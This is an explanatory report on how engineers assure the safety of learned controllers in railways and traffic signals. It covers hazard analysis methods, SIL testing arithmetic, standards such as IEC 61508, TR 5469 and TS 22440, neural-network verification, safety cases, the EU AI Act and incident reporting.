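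The train control system sends a speed code through each section of track. If a train goes faster than the code allows, or enters a section with no code and is not already braking, the system applies the brakes. This enforces speed limits and most red signals, but the system does not calculate the distance a train needs to stop before a fixed point. SEPTA also had not set it up to enforce the last signals before the line's two end stations.

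The approach to Norristown has no speed code. Operators stop on a bridge about 1,100 feet from the end of the track, ask the dispatcher for permission, and press a button that lets the train continue at up to 15 mph. From there, only the operator could stop the train. On two earlier trips that morning, the operator of the train that crashed had begun to brake 12 to 15 seconds before the platform. On the third, he followed the procedure on the bridge and drove normally at first, but he did not brake for the platform and touched no controls in the seconds before the impact.

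Investigators could not establish why. They found no sign of drugs, a mechanical defect or a phone call, and thought fatigue unlikely. The cab camera might have shown what happened, but its recording was corrupt. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the design of the train control system, which left the operator as a single point of failure. That is the right emphasis, because the designers of any system with human operators should expect one of them to lose concentration sooner or later.

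The result would have been the same if a learned controller had been driving and had failed to brake. The accident isn't evidence of how often that would happen, but it does show that anyone who wants to put a learned controller in the cab needs to know which dangers the train's automatic protection covers and where it doesn't apply, not just that the train has it.

SEPTA's repairs only partly fix the problem. It lowered the speed limit near the platform to 5 mph, but the train control system still enforces a limit of 15 mph. It also fitted trip stops, devices beside the track that open a valve on a passing train to apply its brakes. The trip stops leave a train 5.5 feet to stop before the buffer on one track and 1.75 feet on the other, but the shortest stop from 15 mph in the investigators' tests took 23 feet.

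If the brakes slow a train evenly, it can stop from about 7 mph in 5.5 feet and from about 4 mph in 1.75 feet. A train arriving at 11 mph on the first track would still hit the buffer at about 8 mph. SEPTA fitted no trip stops at 69th Street, the other end of the line, because space and access were limited. In August 2017, a moving car had hit a stationary one at that station, and the NTSB reported that all 43 people on the moving car were injured.

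The NTSB would prefer a system that tracks each train continuously and brakes it before any place where it has to stop. It has asked the federal regulator since 2008 to require such systems on urban railways, but the regulator still does not. After a freight train hit a stationary one in Pennsylvania in March 2024, the NTSB found that even the modern automatic system on American main lines does not prevent collisions between trains at restricted speed, which requires the crew to be able to stop short of whatever they see ahead (Progressive Railroading, 2025).

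## Evidence that a system is safe enough to operate

Engineers could have found the gap in Norristown's train protection on paper by asking what would stop the train if its operator did not. Hazard analysis is an organised way of asking such questions before a system enters service. The three methods described here reveal different problems, even when applied to the same junction.

An example junction has a main road, a side road and one pedestrian crossing. A camera counts the cars on each road, and a push button registers pedestrians. Every few seconds, a learned controller picks the next signal phase from a list of conflict-free phases. A conflict monitor checks the lamps, and a fixed timetable is the fallback.

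### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each part of a system, each way it could fail, what would happen as a result, and whether anyone would notice.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-road camera | Reports no cars | Side road gets no green | When drivers complain |
| Push button | Never registers | Pedestrians give up and cross on red | Not from the control room |
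| Push button | Sticks on | Walk signal in every cycle | Probably, but it does little harm |
| Monitor's relay | Sticks closed | None, until two conflicting greens appear | Only in a test |

FMEA is good at finding problems like the one in the last row. A relay can be broken for years without any symptom, so somebody has to schedule a test for it.

Many companies rank the rows by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. The ranking can mislead because a rare, easily noticed failure that kills someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, below a moderate nuisance that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 2019 the car industry's handbook replaced the multiplied score with a table that gives severity more weight.

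FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so it tends to miss combinations of failures. It also offers little help when every part works. Analysts can enter "chooses a bad phase" in the table as a failure of the learned controller, but no worn part causes it, and they can't list the situations that would.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards. Suppose the event is two conflicting greens that last more than half a second. This requires a fault that lights the second green and a monitor that does not respond. If the controller's output switches cause such a fault once in 100,000 hours and the wiring does so once in a million hours, their combined rate is 1.1 × 10^−5 per hour.

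Suppose the monitor fails silently once in a million hours and technicians test it once a year. On average, a failed monitor goes unnoticed for half a year, so the chance that it is not working at any given moment is about 0.44 per cent. Multiplying this by the rate of conflicts the monitor is meant to stop gives 4.8 × 10^−8 per hour, or one dangerous conflict in 21 million hours. A city with 1,000 such junctions would have one about every 28 months. Testing twice a year would halve the rate.

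A fault tree contains only the causes that people put into it, and leaving one out can make the estimated rate much too low. In this tree, if a power surge could damage the switches and the monitor together once in 10 million hours, the overall rate would triple, but an analyst who didn't think of surges would miss this. A fault tree also needs a rate for each cause, and nobody has a sound one for a learned controller making pedestrians wait so long that they step out.

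### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a problem of control. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw who or what controls each part of the system, and examine every command. They ask how a command could be unsafe in four ways. For the walk signal:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
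|---|---|
| Missing | No walk signal for three minutes, so people cross on red |
| Given when it is dangerous | Walk signal as an ambulance approaches the crossing |
| Too early or too late | Walk signal while turning cars are still clearing the junction |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | Signal ends with someone halfway across |

The analysts then ask why each could happen. The walk signal might be missing because the button has failed, because the reward counts only vehicles, or because the supplier left the pedestrian phase out of an update. The analysts also look for mistakes by the supplier and the traffic office, since the drawing includes both.

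A system can be hazardous even when no part of it fails. On a road 14 metres wide, a signal timed for people who walk at 1.2 metres per second gives them 11.7 seconds to cross. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second is still 4.7 metres from the kerb when the time runs out. Neither the FMEA table nor the fault tree above includes this hazard.

STPA gives no probabilities, and it can produce a very long list. The analysts may also miss the stuck relay if they don't look inside the monitor. As with the other methods, the result depends on who does the analysis.

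Two comparisons suggest that the choice of method matters less than each method's advocates claim. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had 21 students apply fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to one car's collision-avoidance system and got broadly similar results. Students' results are a poor guide to how experienced engineers would perform, and one car system is a small sample. Neither study tested a learned controller. A city that can afford it should use STPA for the whole junction and FMEA or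 a fault tree for the monitor, for which failure rates exist.

### How rare is rare enough

Once engineers know the hazards, they choose the safety integrity level (SIL) that each safety function must meet. The table gives the failure rate limits in the standard IEC 61508 for functions that work continuously, and the amount of testing needed to show that a function fails no more often than each level permits.

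| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With 1,000 units on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 3 million | 125 days |
| 3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 300 million | 34 years |

The testing figures assume that failures occur at a constant rate λ, so the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a test long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3.0, so T is about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, the test must last about 300 million hours.

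Even that assumes the system never fails during the test. One failure raises the requirement to about 474 million hours. A system whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in the original 300 million hours.

Strictly speaking, the count of operating hours also restarts whenever the software changes. If a city updates its 1,000 controllers every week, each version runs for a total of 168,000 hours. With no failures, that supports a claim of about one failure in 56,000 hours, which falls short of even SIL 1.

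### The arguments of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 used this arithmetic to argue generally against claiming extreme reliability for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered three ways to establish such reliability. Testing the finished program takes far too long. Extrapolating from how quickly testers find bugs takes just as long, because the last bugs are so rare. Running several independently written versions would help if their failures were independent, but Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that they may not be, and measuring a very low rate of simultaneous failure again takes too many hours of testing.

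In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using probability. If assessors know almost nothing about a program beforehand and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs another s hours without failing is roughly t/(t + s). After a million hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another million without failing, but only about a 1 per cent chance of running another 100 million.

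Simulation is excellent for finding faults but much weaker as proof that few remain. It lets engineers accumulate test hours quickly. A thousand computers, each running a junction at 100 times real speed, get through 300 million simulated hours in 125 days. Engineers can also concentrate on dangerous situations and skip quiet nights. But the results apply to the simulated city. If real pedestrians run for a bus once in 10,000 hours and simulated ones never do, that risk stays untested however many hours are simulated.

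Another reply is that assessors rarely start from ignorance. Suppose a mathematical proof and a good development record make them 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and they think a faulty one would fail once in a million hours. After 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, they should be 99.4 per cent sure, and the expected failure rate falls to about one in 180 million hours. But most of this confidence comes from the initial 90 per cent. If they had started at 50 per cent, the same test would give an expected rate of one failure in 21 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence counts, but doubted that it could justify the most extreme claims.

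The most convincing approach is to have a simpler device enforce the safety limit, so that the complicated program doesn't have to be as reliable. Showing that a learned controller makes at most one dangerous request in 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of testing without one. Showing that the conflict monitor misses at most one conflict in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, which a test bench can run in under nine hours at one trial per second. If the two fail independently, their combined rate is at most one dangerous event in 10 million hours, which would take 30 million hours to show by testing them together.

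Each result holds with 95 per cent confidence, so the two together hold with at least 90 per cent. The trials must also vary realistically, since sending the monitor the same conflict 30,000 times would show very little. The larger assumption is independence, which often fails, as it did in Washington and at Taum Sauk. Still, this is the only reply that reduces the evidence needed without relying mainly on a simulator or on somebody's judgement.

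### Why learned controllers fit the standards badly

Because tests cannot show that software reaches the higher safety integrity levels, IEC 61508 relies heavily on how engineers develop it. They write requirements, divide them into smaller ones, assign each to a piece of code, and check every step, so that they can trace a requirement to the lines that satisfy it.

iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* contains a draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. According to the amendment, engineers can use normal methods to develop a network's training program and the software around the network, but they can't trace a system requirement to particular parts of the trained network.

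The drafters list challenges they are not confident anyone can solve with techniques that exist or are in development. The training data must cover enough cases that any it omits are unlikely to occur in practice. Engineers cannot tell how much of the trained software a test has covered. They must also show that the software learned the right function, which is hard because people choose machine learning mainly for tasks they cannot fully specify.

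The amendment went out for comment in April 2026 and adds no technical requirements. It suggests uses for AI in software that isn't safety-critical and in tools that help developers write tests or documents. The drafters thought it was too early to relax the existing restrictions. This is cautious, but a railway engineer who disagrees would have to explain what should replace the trace from requirement to code, which AI software lacks.

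Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, makes the broader point in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings resist analysis. Statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, but he notes that its use for safety-related software is controversial. Much of that controversy comes from the arithmetic above.

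### ISO/IEC TR 5469

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. According to the report, mature safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report gives an example scheme for classifying AI by what it does and how well engineers can check it. The last column here applies the scheme to the junction.

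| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety function | A vision system that holds cars at red while someone is crossing |
| A2 | Works within a safety function but cannot make its decisions | A program that diagnoses wear in the monitor's relay |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety function | A language model that drafts tests for the monitor |
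| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller whose requests make the monitor act more often |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated them | A traffic forecast on an office screen |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. The ordinary code libraries that a neural network runs on can be Class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. At levels A1 to C, any learning must finish before the system enters service. At level D, the AI may continue to learn, and existing risk-reduction methods are enough whatever its class.

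The scheme's most useful lesson for a city is probably that the same controller can be at different levels for different hazards. For conflicting green signals, the learned controller is at level C, because the monitor performs the safety function. If the city also requires that nobody waits longer than two minutes, and only the learned controller enforces this, the controller is at level A1 for that requirement. A separate timer to enforce the limit would move it back to C.

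The scheme is less helpful for the hardest decision, whether a given network belongs in Class II or III. The properties the network must have depend on the application, so engineers have to choose them case by case, and two competent assessors could disagree.

Ladkin objects that TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system. The document divides AI into a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that consults the model, and it treats the algorithm as fairly ordinary software. In an adaptive controller, by contrast, the learned part itself sends commands to the equipment. NASA, for example, tested a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that helped the pilot keep control when some control surfaces were not working.

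Ladkin overstates part of this objection. He calls the difference between the algorithm's prediction and a controller's command irreconcilable, but concedes that prediction is only one of the report's examples. His stronger point is that engineers cannot treat the controller as a software library and handle its safety with existing methods. He would judge such systems by whether their answers are accurate and whether someone can trace their reasoning.

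### The successor, TS 22440

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements, so nobody can claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC are writing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 covers requirements for AI within a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI as a development tool, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Engineers would use these requirements alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance on the same three cases, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

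Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is a set of worked examples and was still a committee draft in spring 2026. The project record lists 11 April as the end of its comment period.

In a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, explains why engineers want the new rules. He thinks that anyone who had to defend using AI in a safety function today would be asked why they took the risk. But he might one day have to explain why he did not use AI that would have prevented an accident. He also worries about developers who feed data into a system and celebrate if it behaves well, without managing requirements or versions.

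### What neural-network verification can prove

Formal verification can sometimes replace testing for a neural network. Suppose a tiny network compares the queue on the main road, q cars, with the longest wait on the side road, w seconds:

score = max(0, q − 10) − max(0, w − 30)

The main road keeps its green if the score is positive, and the side road gets a green if it is negative. The city wants proof that the side road always gets a green once someone has waited 90 seconds. For a queue of 0 to 40 cars and a wait of 90 to 120 seconds, the first term of the score is between 0 and 30, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is between 60 and 90. The score is therefore between −90 and −30, so the side road gets a green for every combination of queue and wait in these ranges, including those nobody tested.

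If the main road can hold 80 cars, the first term can reach 70 and the score can reach +10. A queue of 80 cars and a wait of 90 seconds produces that score, so the claim is false, and the engineers can work from that example.

Real networks contain many such max(0, …) units, each either on or off, so verification programs have to rule out huge groups of combinations at once, as they do for a large interlocking. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks had 300 units and five inputs, and some of the proofs took hours.

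Newer programs can prove certain properties of image networks with millions of parameters. These properties are usually narrow, for example that slight changes to the brightness of the pixels in one particular photograph will not change the network's answer. The programs cannot prove that a camera never misses a pedestrian, because nobody can define "pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. They are also far from being able to produce comparable proofs for a language model the size of Traffic-R1, which has three billion parameters.

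The size of the neural network therefore matters less than its inputs. A learned signal controller that receives a dozen queue lengths and waiting times is a good candidate for proof, and a city could reasonably ask for one when it buys the system. The proof would not show that the camera counted the queue correctly. A proof about one decision is also little evidence about an hour of decisions, because each decision changes the traffic for the next.

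### Safety cases

A safety case combines this evidence. It starts with a claim about a stated use, such as "this junction is at least as safe for pedestrians as it was under the old timetable", and divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support.

| Claim | Main evidence | Where it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens are rare enough | Fault tree and bench tests of the monitor | Causes shared with the controller |
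| Nobody waits more than two minutes | Separate timer that starts the timetable | People the button does not register |
| Walkers have time to cross | Minimum walk time stored outside the controller | Assumed walking speed |
| The controller stays within its operating range | Tests, staged release and logs of unfamiliar input | Conditions nobody thought of |

TR 5469 uses a safety case, which it calls an "assurance case", as the evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. The case's overall argument has to meet a test of acceptable risk that doesn't depend on the technology. One such test is that risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Another, common on railways, is that a new system is at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.

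Accident records can seldom settle the second test quickly. For example, a new controller could raise a city's true average from ten pedestrian collisions a year at its signals to 12. The city would need about 15 years of records from before the change and 15 from after it to have an even chance of detecting the rise at 95 per cent confidence. It would have to rely instead on events that occur more often, such as long waits and people crossing on red.

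A safety case can also hide danger, because its writers usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a conventional aircraft with no learned system, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. The last column of the table gives some protection against this if someone outside the project fills it in.

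### Guidance for operators

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners issued the main government guidance for operators in December 2025. It recommends first asking whether an established technology would do the job. If AI is the best choice, operators should test it on separate equipment, then with real hardware attached, and only then in live service. They should record its inputs and outputs, limit its active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and set thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

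The advice on suppliers is that contracts should let the operator switch AI features off, and that suppliers should tell their customers if they learn that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Westminster's council was locked out of its own street lamps, which illustrates the more general need for operators to keep control of their systems.

CISA advises against letting language models make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and because it can hallucinate. The first reason also applies to other learned systems, but the guidance lists small predictive models that help keep equipment in a known safe state, and it does not explain how an operator would show that such a model is reliable enough. The advice seems right for language models on present evidence, since their training methods provide no failure rate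 and the proofs that work for small networks do not extend to them.

The guidance itself leaves out a risk in its worked example, an AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator. The only risk it mentions is that staff might replace equipment too early, but the system could also miss a failure, which could be much worse. HSE found this kind of omission most often among its incidents. The three technical standards that CISA recommends also concern cybersecurity, although the agencies acknowledge that current AI standards suit office computing better than physical plant.

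A paper in the journal *Smart Cities* proposes 111 safeguards, or controls, for operators of electricity networks. Operators can use such a long list to check for anything they have forgotten, but working through it can become the kind of paperwork exercise that failed to protect the Nimrod's crew, unless someone decides which controls matter most for a particular network.

### The EU AI Act and what is binding

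The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and technical documents, and design for human oversight. Breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

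It is unclear how much of a city's AI this covers. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. That could include a learned signal controller. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment and are not needed for the infrastructure to function. That description fits a learned conflict monitor well but the main controller badly, because the signals do not work without the controller. A city shouldn't assume that its controller is exempt.

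Metros are not on the infrastructure list, and most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law. For listed infrastructure, suppliers generally assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027 |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it |
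| TR 5469 | Information only |
| TS 22440 | Unfinished; will contain requirements, but a standard alone is not law |
| Joint guidance by CISA and partners | Voluntary |
| The 111 controls | Research proposal |

Voluntary documents can still matter after an accident. Ladkin points out that courts treat IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done, even if they contain no formal requirements. An operator that ignored TR 5469 might therefore have to explain why.

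### Incident reporting

Reporting is much better for attacks and disasters than for less noticeable failures. CISA refers operators to a voluntary scheme for sharing information about AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities. That scheme would not cover a learned controller that left pedestrians waiting because its camera was dirty.

The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, whether or not an attack caused them. These include deaths, serious injuries, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU cybersecurity directive NIS2 already covers accidental failures at many energy and transport operators if the disruption is severe. A near miss at a crossing would probably not have to be reported under either law.

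In the United States, utilities must report large power disturbances, and companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving. But nobody appears to collect national figures on safety breaches that hurt no one when the cause is a traffic signal or street lamp. Police crash reports generally record what the drivers did, but seldom which software version was controlling the traffic signals.

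Missing reports weaken every calculation that depends on operating experience. Suppose a supplier states that its controllers have run for 300 million hours with no reported dangerous failure. If operators report every failure, this record supports a rate below one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. If they report only one in five, it supports only a rate below one per 20 million hours, which is not enough for SIL 4.
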